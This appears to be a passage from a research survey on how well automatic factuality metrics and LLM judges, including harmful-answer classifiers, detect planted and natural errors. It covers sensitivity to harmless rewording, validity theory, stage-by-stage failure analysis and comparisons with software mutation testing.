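| HarmBench classifier, original style | 22.0% | 22.7% | 25.3% | 35.2% |
| HarmBench classifier, story style | 14.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 24.0% |

At low rates, nearly everything the judges flag is a false alarm. ShieldGemma's estimate of 18% is close to the true rate of 20% only because its false alarms nearly offset the half of the harmful answers it misses. A test at a single rate could therefore make a poor judge look excellent. The last two rows show that style can reverse a comparison between models. With the HarmBench classifier, a model that tells stories and gives harmful answers 20% of the time would appear slightly safer than a model with a plainer style and a true rate of 5%.

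Solving the formula for $r$ corrects a measured rate, but only if $t$ and $f$ are right for the model in question. If a developer corrected the storytelling model's 24% with the classifier's error rates for the original style, the estimate would be $(24-22)/66$, or 3%, instead of 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes this bias when several models share one set of error rates, and shows that it grows as $t-f$ shrinks. Wu and Resnick likewise find that estimates from a stronger classifier are less affected when its error rates change between collections.

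Uncertainty about the error rates also affects decisions about whether a model is safe enough. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that certifies a model only if the measured rate is below a cutoff. For a limit $\alpha$ on the true harmful rate and a 5% risk of certifying a model that exceeds it, the cutoff is

$$c=\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n}+\alpha^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{n_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

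Here $\alpha'=f+(t-f)\alpha$ is the measured rate expected at the limit, $n$ is the number of answers judged, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of labelled harmful and harmless answers used to estimate $t$ and $f$.

Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers, WildGuard judges 10,000 answers, and its error rates are estimated from 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, as in the study by Eiras and colleagues. A model exactly at the limit would have an expected measured rate of 16.3%, but uncertainty in the error rates lowers the cutoff for passing to about 9%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would fail, because its measured rate would be about 12%. With 1,000 labelled harmless answers instead of 50, the cutoff would rise to about 14.6%, and a model would usually pass if fewer than about 3% of its answers were harmful.

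## Do scores change when the facts stay the same?

Many scores do change when the facts stay the same. This complicates every test with planted errors, because an edit can change the score whether or not it makes a claim false. If a planted error lowers a metric's score by 5 points on average, but a paraphrase that keeps every fact lowers it by 4, only about 1 of the 5 points is likely to be due to the falsehood.

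*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for an LLM judge. Its verdict should stay the same after a harmless edit and change after an edit that alters what it is supposed to judge. Both conditions are necessary because a useless judge can meet either one alone, the first by always giving the same verdict and the second by changing its verdict after every edit. Gharsallah and colleagues, who measured only the response to errors, likewise write that a full description of a metric requires both tests.

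### Corrections and rewordings of summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared how metrics respond to changes in facts and changes in wording, but they removed errors instead of planting them. They took faulty summaries that people had corrected with small edits, which should raise the score. They also had GPT-4 rewrite summaries in eight ways meant to leave the facts alone, such as paraphrasing, substituting synonyms and reordering sentences.

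They tested six metrics. QuestEval uses question answering, and SummaC-Conv is a version of the entailment metric SummaC. AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck are models trained to score texts. For the sixth, they prompted GPT-4o mini to give a consistency score.

Corrections did not noticeably raise the scores of QuestEval or SummaC-Conv. They did change the scores of the three trained models, but harmless edits also had a strong effect on UniEval and AlignScore scores. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to rewordings with a negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize" and adjusting the rest of the sentence to match. Only the prompted model consistently gave the corrected summaries higher scores and changed its scores little after the other edits.

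One of the eight edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source to a faulty summary. For SummaC-Conv and the three trained models, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. Some rise is reasonable if a metric averages over sentences, because the false sentence becomes a smaller share of the summary. But if one of three sentences is false, adding a true one raises the supported share only from 67% to 75%, while correcting the false one raises it to 100%.

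### Adding words without content

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores with phrases that contain no facts. They searched high-scoring summaries for typical word pairs and arrived at the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document. On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv and the three trained models, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did. This was often more than the gain from replacing a small summarization model with a much larger one, so a developer could move up a leaderboard by adding one of these phrases.

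Averaging explains some of these gains. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has "structural memory", 0.98 to the phrase "The document discusses", and 0.49 to the two together, which is the average of the separate scores. UniEval's example fits the same pattern. In the examples for AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, the combined score was well above the average, so the phrase must also have affected the score in some other way.

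The phrases barely changed the prompted model's scores. The experiments don't establish why, but it's probably partly because the model grades the whole summary at once, so an extra sentence can't raise an average. The model may also depend less on superficial features. To test for this dependence, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human labels from features such as word overlap and length. Every metric did worse on the summaries that this classifier got confidently wrong, with the sharpest drops for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. UniEval and MiniCheck held up almost as well as the prompted model on these summaries, but the empty phrases still raised their scores, so dependence on superficial features can't fully explain why some metrics react to the phrases and others don't.

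### A judge's own knowledge

The prompted model, GPT-4o mini, was instead less reliable when the source document was false. Ramprasad and Wallace took claims from Wikipedia and paired each with a false version and a document rewritten to support that version. Given the rewritten document, the model should score a summary containing the false version above one containing the true version. It scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in about 3% of these cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. The average gap between their scores also narrowed.

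The model's own knowledge therefore influenced its scores. Still, in about 97% of the cases with a rewritten document, the summary that the document supported scored at least as high as the other. This result hardly supports the claim in the abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, that the model likely relies more on its knowledge than on the source.

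Planted errors usually contradict both the source and real-world facts. A judge can catch the wrong date for a famous battle without reading the source, so its detection rate may overstate how well it would check a company's internal report.

### Rewordings of long summaries

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied seven of these edits to summaries of much longer texts. The 711 summaries came from three datasets: science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and answers based on several computer science papers. The sources averaged about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. Because most of the metrics were designed for short texts, each summary sentence was scored against the source passages most similar to it. The summary's score was the average of its sentences' best scores.

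The table shows average scores on the legal summaries after four of the seven edits. SummaC-ZS is the simpler version of SummaC.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
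| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

On one dataset, paraphrasing lowered the average scores from AlignScore and SummaC-Conv by about a third, and those from BARTScore by nearly half. On the other two datasets, it changed no average by more than 0.04. A metric that is stable on one kind of text can therefore be unstable on another. Averages also hide changes in individual summaries, because increases and decreases cancel out.

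The largest drops were in MiniCheck and UniEval scores after negations were added, and they are probably not a fault in the metrics. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations without changing the meaning, but an entailment classifier found that 54% to 68% of the resulting sentences contradicted the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory on its own even when the whole summary keeps its meaning, but the meaning seems to change in their own example. The original states that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, usually from large datasets. The edited version states that they do not learn from such observations, usually from small datasets.

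If many of the edits are like this one, the two metrics' lower scores were correct, and the metrics whose scores did not change missed errors. On the science fiction summaries, AlignScore rose from 0.18 to 0.20 after the same edit.

Scores also changed when the summary stayed the same. On the legal texts, AlignScore averaged 0.36 when each retrieved source sentence stood alone, 0.52 with one neighboring sentence on either side, and 0.64 with two. This 0.28 increase is twice the largest change any edit in the table caused in AlignScore's average, so scores are comparable only if the retrieval settings are identical.

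Mujahid and colleagues also examined whether claims that contain a lot of information are harder to check. They measured each claim's average similarity to all sentences in the source rather than counting its facts, assuming that a broad, compressed claim resembles many of them. Scores fell as this similarity rose for legal texts and, less clearly, for science fiction. For many metrics, however, scores rose with similarity on the scientific answers, perhaps because several papers repeated the same statement. Nobody labelled which claims were true, so the lower scores could reflect real errors in the claims as well as the metrics' difficulty with evidence spread across the source.

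### True and false versions of the same number

Numbers allow a cleaner comparison because the same kind of edit can keep a value or change it. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took true claims from fact-checking sites and rewrote their numbers as words, rounded figures or ranges. For example, "25 percent" became "between 20 and 30 percent" in a true version and "between 30 and 40 percent" in a false one. Language models then judged whether each claim was true, given its evidence.

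The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of claims each accepted as true. The figures for false versions are 100 minus the published accuracy, so they include a few invalid answers.

| Model | True number in words | False number in words | True range | False range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93 | 43 | 80 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 | 31 | 70 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 27 | 55 | 9 |
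| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 16 | 44 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 14 | 73 | 8 |

GPT-4o mini looks the most robust on the true versions alone, but it also accepted the most false ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 93% of the false ranges, but also more than half of the true ones. GPT-5's acceptance rate was 65 percentage points higher for true ranges than for false ones, while Gemini's was only 37 points higher.

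The false numbers written as words were probably easier to accept because they were generally only about 10% too high. In its reasoning about one claim, a model treated the difference between $330,000 and the $300,000 in the evidence as minor. The false rounded numbers were off by 40% or 50% before rounding, so the results can't show whether the form of a number or the size of the error mattered more.

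One possible remedy is to include examples of altered claims in the prompt. Aarnes and Setty found that models caught more false numbers with these examples. But the examples made Qwen3 32B, run without extended reasoning, stricter without improving its ability to tell true ranges from false ones. The share of false ranges it rejected rose from 80% to 89%, while the share of true ranges it accepted fell from 62% to 44%. The gap between its acceptance rates for true and false ranges therefore shrank by about 9 points.

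### Reporting both responses

For a metric that returns a number, one way to combine the two responses is to compare the drop from a planted error with the spread of changes from harmless edits. Let $\bar d_{\text{err}}$ be the average drop after a planted error, $\bar d_{\text{harm}}$ the average drop after a harmless edit, and $s_{\text{harm}}$ the standard deviation of the individual changes after harmless edits. The ratio is

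$$R=\frac{\bar d_{\text{err}}-\bar d_{\text{harm}}}{s_{\text{harm}}}$$

If harmless edits raise the score as often and by as much as they lower it, $\bar d_{\text{harm}}$ is zero and $R$ is the drop divided by the spread.

Suppose the metric that drops 5 points after a planted error and 4 after a harmless edit has a spread of 2 points, which gives it a ratio of 0.5. Another metric drops 2 points on average after a planted error and doesn't change on average after a harmless edit. Its spread is 0.5 points, so its ratio is 4. Each metric is then given a cutoff that only 5% of harmless edits exceed. If each metric's changes follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of edit, the first metric's drop exceeds its cutoff for about 13% of planted errors and the second's for about 99%, even though the second metric's average drop is less than half as large.

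The ratio depends on the choice of harmless edits. They should change about as many words as the planted errors do, because edits that change a single comma would make almost any metric look excellent. Some of the spread may also be run-to-run noise. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much a judge's verdicts change when its prompt is reworded, and compares that with how consistent the verdicts are across repeated runs.

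Testing a judge that returns verdicts requires a different method, because a stricter judge flags more harmless edits as well as more harmful ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues asked seven judges for graded scores on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They then set each judge's cutoff so that at least 90% of harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, the judges then changed their verdicts for only 32% of the edits that made a claim overreach. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so for 56%, and Llama 4 Scout did so for 9%.

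Dividing the drop in a metric's score by its full range, as Gabriel and colleagues' bounds allow, doesn't remove the need to test harmless edits. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) changed single terms in Quebec statutes, such as "must" to "may". One version of BERTScore always ranked the original above the altered sentence, but its score dropped by only 2% of the range between an identical and an unrelated sentence. A two-way entailment metric dropped by 67% of its range. However, its scores for sentences compared with themselves averaged only 0.78, and Baral acknowledges that the test lacks paraphrases, so the 67% may partly reflect the change in wording.

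### Which edits are harmless?

These comparisons depend on edits that leave the facts unchanged, and people disagree about which edits do. Chen, Chen and colleagues had three annotators check their edits. The annotators nearly always agreed that changes of format, style or word order left the facts unchanged. But the model that wrote the edits had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. In a first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, a majority of annotators found that 67% of the sentences no longer made the same claims. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%.

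The annotators still disagreed about sentences that described something more precisely. One thought the added precision changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen, Chen and colleagues excluded both padding and elaboration from their results.

Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the purpose of the text. Rounding $1,025 to "about 1000 dollars" is fine in a news report but not in an invoice. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a quiz question that asked for two terms used to describe weather. A model had paraphrased the answer choice "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected because the paraphrase described the same things but no longer gave two terms. Similarly, shortening a summary leaves the remaining claims true but should lower a score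 that measures recall.

Checking the edits with language models is cheaper than asking people, but it can discard many good edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two models to check whether edits to reviews had changed the intended opinion and little else. Keeping only the edits that passed both models' checks removed 84% of the failed edits, but also half of those that people had labelled as successful. A similarly strict filter for harmless edits might keep mainly the mildest rewordings and make a metric look more stable than it is.

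Mechanical edits avoid most of these disputes. Ghafouri, for example, reordered fields and added trailing zeros, which hardly anyone would call a change of fact. But such edits reveal little about how a metric handles ordinary rewording. The paraphrases in the FBI benchmark are closer to the variation between real answers, but someone has to check that each one leaves the facts unchanged. Reporting results separately for each kind of edit at least lets readers leave out the kinds they don't consider harmless.

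## When does an unchanged score reveal a blind spot?

An unchanged score reveals a blind spot only if simpler explanations, such as an edit that left the text true, have been ruled out. This reasoning rests on an idea from psychology. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. An IQ test, for example, measures intelligence only if differences in intelligence produce differences in scores. A correlation between the two isn't enough, because both could depend on something else, such as schooling.

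Psychologists can rarely check this by experiment, since they can't change a person's intelligence and leave everything else alone. Planting an error in a text comes close to changing only its truth. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which presents a method for generating metrics automatically, draws on Borsboom's work and includes a similar test. A language model makes outputs worse, and a good metric should give them lower scores but keep scores stable when quality stays the same.

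### What each result implies

If many texts become false in the same way and their average score doesn't change, the causal condition fails for that kind of error in those texts. Earlier agreement with human labels doesn't change this, because that agreement may have come from other differences between the texts, such as length. The metric may still respond to other kinds of error.

A falling score doesn't by itself show that a metric detects false content, because harmless edits might lower it as well. The definition of validity also requires only that the attribute affect the score, however weakly. In Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, validity is all or nothing, and how well a test measures is a separate question. A metric could therefore be valid in this sense but useless, for example if it takes off only a tenth of a point for a fatal error.

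### Other explanations, in the order to check them

The prediction that a score will fall depends on the metric and on several assumptions about the test. It makes sense to check the edit first, since the other checks are pointless if the text is still true. Chen, Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to go beyond their evidence, then asked three annotators to compare each pair of sentences without telling them which one had been edited. A majority agreed that the edited sentence claimed more for 246 of 288 edits, but for only 26 of the 45 that restated a single observation as a general fact. The annotators mostly agreed with each other about these 45 edits, which often hadn't changed the claim.

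A judge that caught 60% of the 26 real exaggerations and correctly ignored the other 19 edits would appear to have a detection rate of only 35%. Having people compare the pairs blind, then recalculating the rate from the pairs they confirm, would settle whether the judge has a blind spot. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing LLM judges, also requires each type of edit to come with a statement of where it applies and how it should change the verdict, which makes an awkward result harder to explain away.

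If the text is false, the metric may not have received the evidence that shows it. The error may be outside what the judge sees, or a search may have failed. *FEVER* (2018) introduced a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and its baseline system found no correct evidence in 58% of the cases the researchers examined by hand. To test this explanation, the experimenter gives the metric the passage that contradicts the planted error and scores both versions again. If the altered text now scores lower, the metric can recognize the error when it has the evidence. This result shows what to repair, but the original score is still untrustworthy because the complete system missed the error.

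An unchanged score may also result from a small test or a limited range of scores. A small test can miss a real drop, and only an equivalence test can show that any change is negligible. A metric that gives the original 0.02 out of 1 has almost no room to fall. At the other end, a judge may detect that an altered answer is slightly worse but still give it the top grade. Chen, Chen and colleagues counted how many different cutoffs each judge's grades allowed. GLM-4.7 Flash had only two and caught 17% of the exaggerations, so coarse grading may explain part of its poor result. But coarse grading can't explain why Llama 4 Scout, which had six cutoffs, caught only 9%.

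One way to investigate an unchanged score is to plant a gross error, such as by making half of the claims false. If the score still doesn't change, the scores may be stuck at one end of the scale, and the experimenter can try originals with middling scores or a finer scale. If the score drops, the scale works, and the experimenter still needs to check whether the test was large enough to detect a smaller drop.

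The error may also be diluted among many true claims. To check, the experimenter plants the same error in a short and a long version of the text. If the score drops a lot in the short version but only slightly in the long one, the metric detects the error but averages it with the true claims. If the score doesn't change in the short version either, dilution isn't the cause.

Finally, the metric may not be meant to cover the error. A precision score, for example, isn't meant to measure omissions. With an LLM judge, the experimenter can add the missing criterion to the prompt and repeat the test. With a fixed metric, the experimenter has to test the decision that the score supports. If a developer uses a precision score to choose between two models, the experimenter can prepare two sets of answers that are identical except that one omits information, then compare their scores. If the incomplete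 set scores the same or higher, the metric has a blind spot for that decision even though it works as defined.

Psychologists disagree about how to describe such a case. Borsboom treats validity as a property of the test, so a precision score remains valid as a measure of precision. The more common view, which he attributes to Samuel Messick among others, treats validity as a property of how scores are interpreted. On that view, "this answer has few unsupported claims" may be a valid interpretation and "this answer is reliable" an invalid one. Either way, the developer can't use the score as evidence that nothing important is missing.

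### Finding the stage that fails

Borsboom and colleagues argue that research on validity should study the processes through which an attribute affects the test score. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes these processes in FActScore and similar metrics as separate stages of claim extraction, evidence retrieval and claim verification, after which the verdicts are averaged. An experimenter can replace one stage's output with correct answers, leave the other stages unchanged, and see whether the score starts to respond to the false content.

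Here is an invented example. Each text contains 20 claims, and the planted error is a wrong dose in one of them, so a perfect metric would take off 5 points. The extractor keeps the dose in 90% of the texts. When it does, the search finds a passage with the right dose 30% of the time. Given both, the verifier accepts the true dose and rejects the false one in 80% of cases. Whenever a stage fails, the original and the altered claim get the same verdict. The metric then catches $0.9\times0.3\times0.8=21.6\%$ of the errors. The experimenter doesn't know these rates in advance but sees the following results:

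| Stage replaced with correct answers | Errors caught | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 1.1 |
| Claim extraction | 24% | 1.2 |
| Evidence retrieval | 72% | 3.6 |
| Verification | 27% | 1.4 |
| All three | 100% | 5.0 |

Retrieval is the main problem. The correct answer for the verifier must be the verdict that follows from the retrieved passages, not the truth about the dose. Otherwise, replacing the verifier would also hide the failed searches, and the experimenter would blame the wrong stage.

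Averaging still limits the drop in the last row to 5 points. If the dose made up half of the score's total weight, the drop would be 50 points with perfect verdicts and about 11 with the original stages.

Replacing one stage at a time can mislead when two stages are weak. If the verifier in the example were right only 30% of the time, the metric would catch 8% of the errors. Correcting either retrieval or verification alone would raise this to 27%, but correcting both would raise it to 90%. Experimenters should also test replacing stages in combination.

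Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used this method on a system that writes captions for images. One component listed the objects and activities in the image, another wrote possible captions from the list, and a third chose the best caption. Crowdworkers corrected the output of a component, the system continued from there, and other workers rated the final captions. Of 1,000 captions, 57.8% were satisfactory at first. Correcting the final choice raised this most, to 73.6%, although the designers had expected the first component to matter most. Correcting the list raised it to 68.0%, and removing badly written captions raised it to 59.3%. With all the corrections, it reached 86.9%.

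Some corrections made the captions worse. Correcting only the activities in the list slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. In one case, the workers removed from the list a computer that wasn't a prominent part of the image. The caption writer then produced a caption about a person, because it treated a teddy bear wearing glasses as an improbable combination. So a stage can be faulty even if correcting it doesn't improve the result, because a later stage may be unable to use the correction.

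Similar experiments in *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an image's content agrees with facts about the world, show how much evidence can matter to a checking system. With the correct evidence, an AI agent's accuracy on questions that required outside knowledge rose from 15% to 60%. Giving the agent the correct identity of the object shown raised its accuracy on one group of questions from 10% to 26% but lowered it on another from 25% to 23%. Even with all the reference information (the correct identity, attributes and evidence), its overall accuracy was 75%.

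The fault can also lie in how two stages connect. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators labelled these claims and marked the sentences in news articles that settled each one. Splitting the rumours improved a model's verdicts only when each small claim came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole rumour's evidence for every small claim didn't help and often made the results worse. A retrieval stage can therefore find the right article and still give the verifier a lot of text that is poorly matched to the claim being checked.

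*DocScope* (2026) gave models cumulative help with questions about long documents. The models first received only the relevant pages, then also the locations of the relevant regions, and finally the facts in those regions. The paper identified extracting facts as the main bottleneck. This design measures how much each addition helps once the earlier stages are correct, whereas replacing the output of one stage at a time measures how much fixing that stage alone would help the existing system.

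Correct answers for each stage usually take a lot of work to produce. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) provides human annotations for seven steps of fact-checking, but for only 110 answers. Planted errors reduce this work because the experimenter already knows the false claim and the correct verdict, and often has the passage that contradicts the claim. Scoring the stages separately takes less work. *EAVer* (2026), for example, reports how well the extracted claims match a human list and what share of the unsupported claims the verifier wrongly accepts. These figures can reveal a weak stage, but they don't measure how much repairing it would change the final score.

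### Blind spots traced to their causes

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that several popular metrics did not penalize serious damage to a text, and examined why. The study mostly tested general measures of text quality, rather than factuality metrics, on Wikipedia paragraphs, news summaries and translations. The researchers damaged human-written texts in many ways, including cutting off the end, reordering sentences and adding negations. A metric failed a test if the damaged texts scored no worse on average than the originals, or if more damage of the same kind did not lower the score further. Most metrics passed most tests.

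One failure concerned MAUVE, which compares a collection of machine-written texts with a human-written one. It represents each text by the vector that a language model produces for the last token. He and colleagues suspected that this vector might contain little information about the beginning of the text, so they replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones at different positions. The table gives the scores, out of a maximum of 1, with two language models.

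| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

With GPT-2, the default model, the score almost collapsed after an error at the end of the text but barely changed after one at the start. The errors were of the same kind, so neither the size of the edit nor the range of the score can explain the difference. Replacing GPT-2 with RoBERTa removed the problem, so the fault lies in the stage that turns texts into vectors. He et al. also found that GPT-2 mostly draws on nearby tokens, while RoBERTa draws on important tokens throughout the text. This plausibly explains the blind spot, but they inspected only two texts, and the models differ in other ways too.

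BERTScore had a different problem with summaries that broke off early. Its recall fell as more of the summary disappeared, but its precision rose, so the combined F1 score didn't fall. He et al. suggest that different summaries of an article tend to resemble each other most at the beginning, so the part that remained matched the references better. Reporting precision and recall separately would show the drop in recall.

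He et al. also tested the averaging step in BARTScore, which rates a summary by its average log-probability per token. An entire article submitted as its own summary scored −0.37, better than the −1.38 of real summaries. When they summed the log-probabilities instead, the copied article scored −166 and the real summaries −83, so the real summaries correctly ranked higher. This shows that averaging caused the error, but summing is not a good replacement because it favors very short summaries.

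He et al. warn that a failed test shows a weakness in only one respect, and that a metric that passes every test may still have untested blind spots. BLEU passed every translation test, although newer metrics agree better with human ratings.

### How far a blind spot generalizes

A blind spot for one kind of error may not extend to similar kinds. Chen, Chen and colleagues distinguished between edits that make a claim cover more cases and edits that make it sound more certain. All seven judges caught more of the first group, averaging 38%, compared with 26% for the second. Rates also varied widely within each group. The judges caught 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but 30% of those that widened the population. Among the edits that increased certainty, they caught 38% of the removed conditions but only 21% of the removed hedges, such as "may". Someone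 who had tested only removed conditions would have underestimated how often the judges miss removed hedges.

A metric's performance also depends on the kind of text. He and colleagues tried metrics on mostly one-sentence translations, and all of them passed the test with missing endings, although several failed it on summaries. The translations closely resembled their references, so a missing part was easier to notice. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) compares metrics that check whether sources support an answer, using 1,610 human-labelled answers from four datasets. An entailment metric was the best on one dataset and no better than chance on another. Agreement between the metrics' rankings on the four datasets was only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

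The judges in the same experiment by Chen, Chen and colleagues differed widely, so results for one judge or version may not apply to the next. A metric can also change while keeping its name if it runs on a different model, as MAUVE did. Experimenters should therefore record the exact version and settings and repeat the test after an update.

The cause of a blind spot is the best guide to how far the finding applies. If the blind spot follows from the metric's definition, it will persist with any text and any model. For example, a precision score doesn't count omissions, and a judge can't detect errors outside its input. If the blind spot comes from what a model has or hasn't learned, the finding applies only to that model and similar texts until someone repeats the test on other models or texts.

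## Do results from planted errors hold for the errors models make?

Tests with planted errors often rank evaluators in roughly the right order, but they don't reliably predict how many natural errors (those models make on their own) an evaluator will catch. Planted errors may be easier to spot, and they may differ from natural errors in kind or in how often each kind occurs. Models also make some errors that nobody would think to plant. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on translation from Sinhala, cites Guerreiro and colleagues, who argue that planted translation errors differ fundamentally from natural ones, which include sentences unrelated to the source.

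Planting errors is still useful because the experimenter knows how many there are and where. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which presents a benchmark of planted errors, describes natural errors as infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to label. Errors by people can also be rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations, about 1.7%.

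*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) describes a middle way, which it calls semi-natural. The experimenter makes errors more likely, for example by withholding a passage the model needs, but the model still makes them itself. Such a test overrepresents the kind of errors that the missing passage causes, so it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

### Real and planted faults in software

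Software engineers have compared planted faults with real ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) searched the histories of five Java programs for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. Of 1,179 candidates, they kept 357 faults that they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. They also made 230,000 mutants, which are copies of the programs with one small planted fault each.

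For each real fault, they compared two sets of tests that differed only by the test that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the set with that test should also kill more mutants. It did in 362 of 480 comparisons (75%), covering 73% of the faults. This was partly because some of the extra tests ran code that no other test had run, where they would kill mutants anyway. In the 258 comparisons where the extra test ran no new code, the set with it killed more mutants only 59% of the time.

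The other 27% of the faults had no matching mutant. Just and colleagues judged that better rules for making mutants could cover 32 of these 95 faults, but they saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63, or about 17% of all faults. In 37 of those, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. In another fault, the program checked whether the product of two numbers was zero when it should have checked each number separately. The product of two nonzero numbers can be computed as zero if it falls outside the range the computer can represent.

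A second experiment used 35,141 automatically generated sets of tests. For 182 of 194 real faults, the sets that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it, even when the scores counted only mutants in code that both sets ran. Mutants are therefore useful for comparing tests, but a perfect mutation score wouldn't show that the tests catch every real fault.

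Planted errors aren't always easier to detect than real ones. In software testing, Andrews and two co-authors (2005) found that mutants, which are faults generated automatically, resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Similarly, metrics separated faithful from unfaithful summaries less well on BUMP, where crowdworkers planted the errors, than on two sets of natural summaries.

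### Planted and natural errors in summaries

In text, the early evidence was discouraging. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel and colleagues found metrics that tracked planted errors almost perfectly but hardly responded to the errors in a model's own summaries. To see how the errors themselves differ, Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, sorted the errors in 100 summaries that the model BART wrote of BBC articles and in 50 summaries that ten models wrote of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

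Content that was not in the article made up 60% of BART's errors. In the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, most errors were distortions of content that was in the article, often introduced when a model shortened or merged sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were actually in hospital after a trip there. The planted errors were mainly swapped names, numbers and pronouns, or came from a paraphrasing program's lower-ranked outputs. Their mix of error types did not match that of either set of summaries.

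Goyal and Durrett then trained classifiers on the planted errors. The classifiers were right over 90% of the time on new planted errors, but only 64% to 77% of the time on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 51% to 54% on BBC summaries, where guessing would give 50%. Training on 2,000 human-labelled BBC summaries raised the best result on BBC summaries to 78.7%. But that classifier reached only 55.9% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so a classifier trained on natural errors from one source can do poorly on those from another.

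This experiment concerns training, where a classifier can learn patterns specific to the planting method. A metric that was not trained on planted errors can't learn these patterns, so its results may transfer better to the errors models make.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent comparison, *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses image captions of about 200 words. Annotators corrected captions that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for 1,000 images, and their corrections marked the natural errors. Another model then planted errors in the corrected captions. The benchmark excludes any of these errors that GPT-5.2 could find from the caption alone.

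The table shows the percentage of wrong words that two models found when they had both the image and the caption.

| Type of error | Gemini 3 Pro, planted | Gemini 3 Pro, natural | GPT-5.4, planted | GPT-5.4, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 55 | 12 | 63 | 13 |
| Color | 72 | 10 | 70 | 7 |
| Position | 63 | 9 | 56 | 12 |
| Text in the image | 88 | 40 | 86 | 26 |

Within every error type, natural errors were much harder to find than planted ones, so a different mix of types can't explain the gap. GPT-5.4 did no better than Gemini, which was checking its own captions, so the gap probably doesn't come from Gemini misreading the image the same way twice. A likelier explanation is that a strong model gets the easy details right, so the errors left in its captions concern details that are hard for any model to see, while planted errors can also fall on easy details.

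The ranking of the models changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between their overall scores on planted and natural errors. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the planted errors and Qwen3.5-397B did best on the natural ones.

*DataTrace* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find the cause of a fault in a data-processing system. Two of the three models did better on natural faults than on planted ones. GPT-5's first guess was right for 70% of natural faults and 43% of planted ones, and GPT-5 mini's for 45% and 19%. GPT-4o mini's was right about a tenth of the time on both. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but three models would do so by chance one time in six, and the natural set had only ten incidents.

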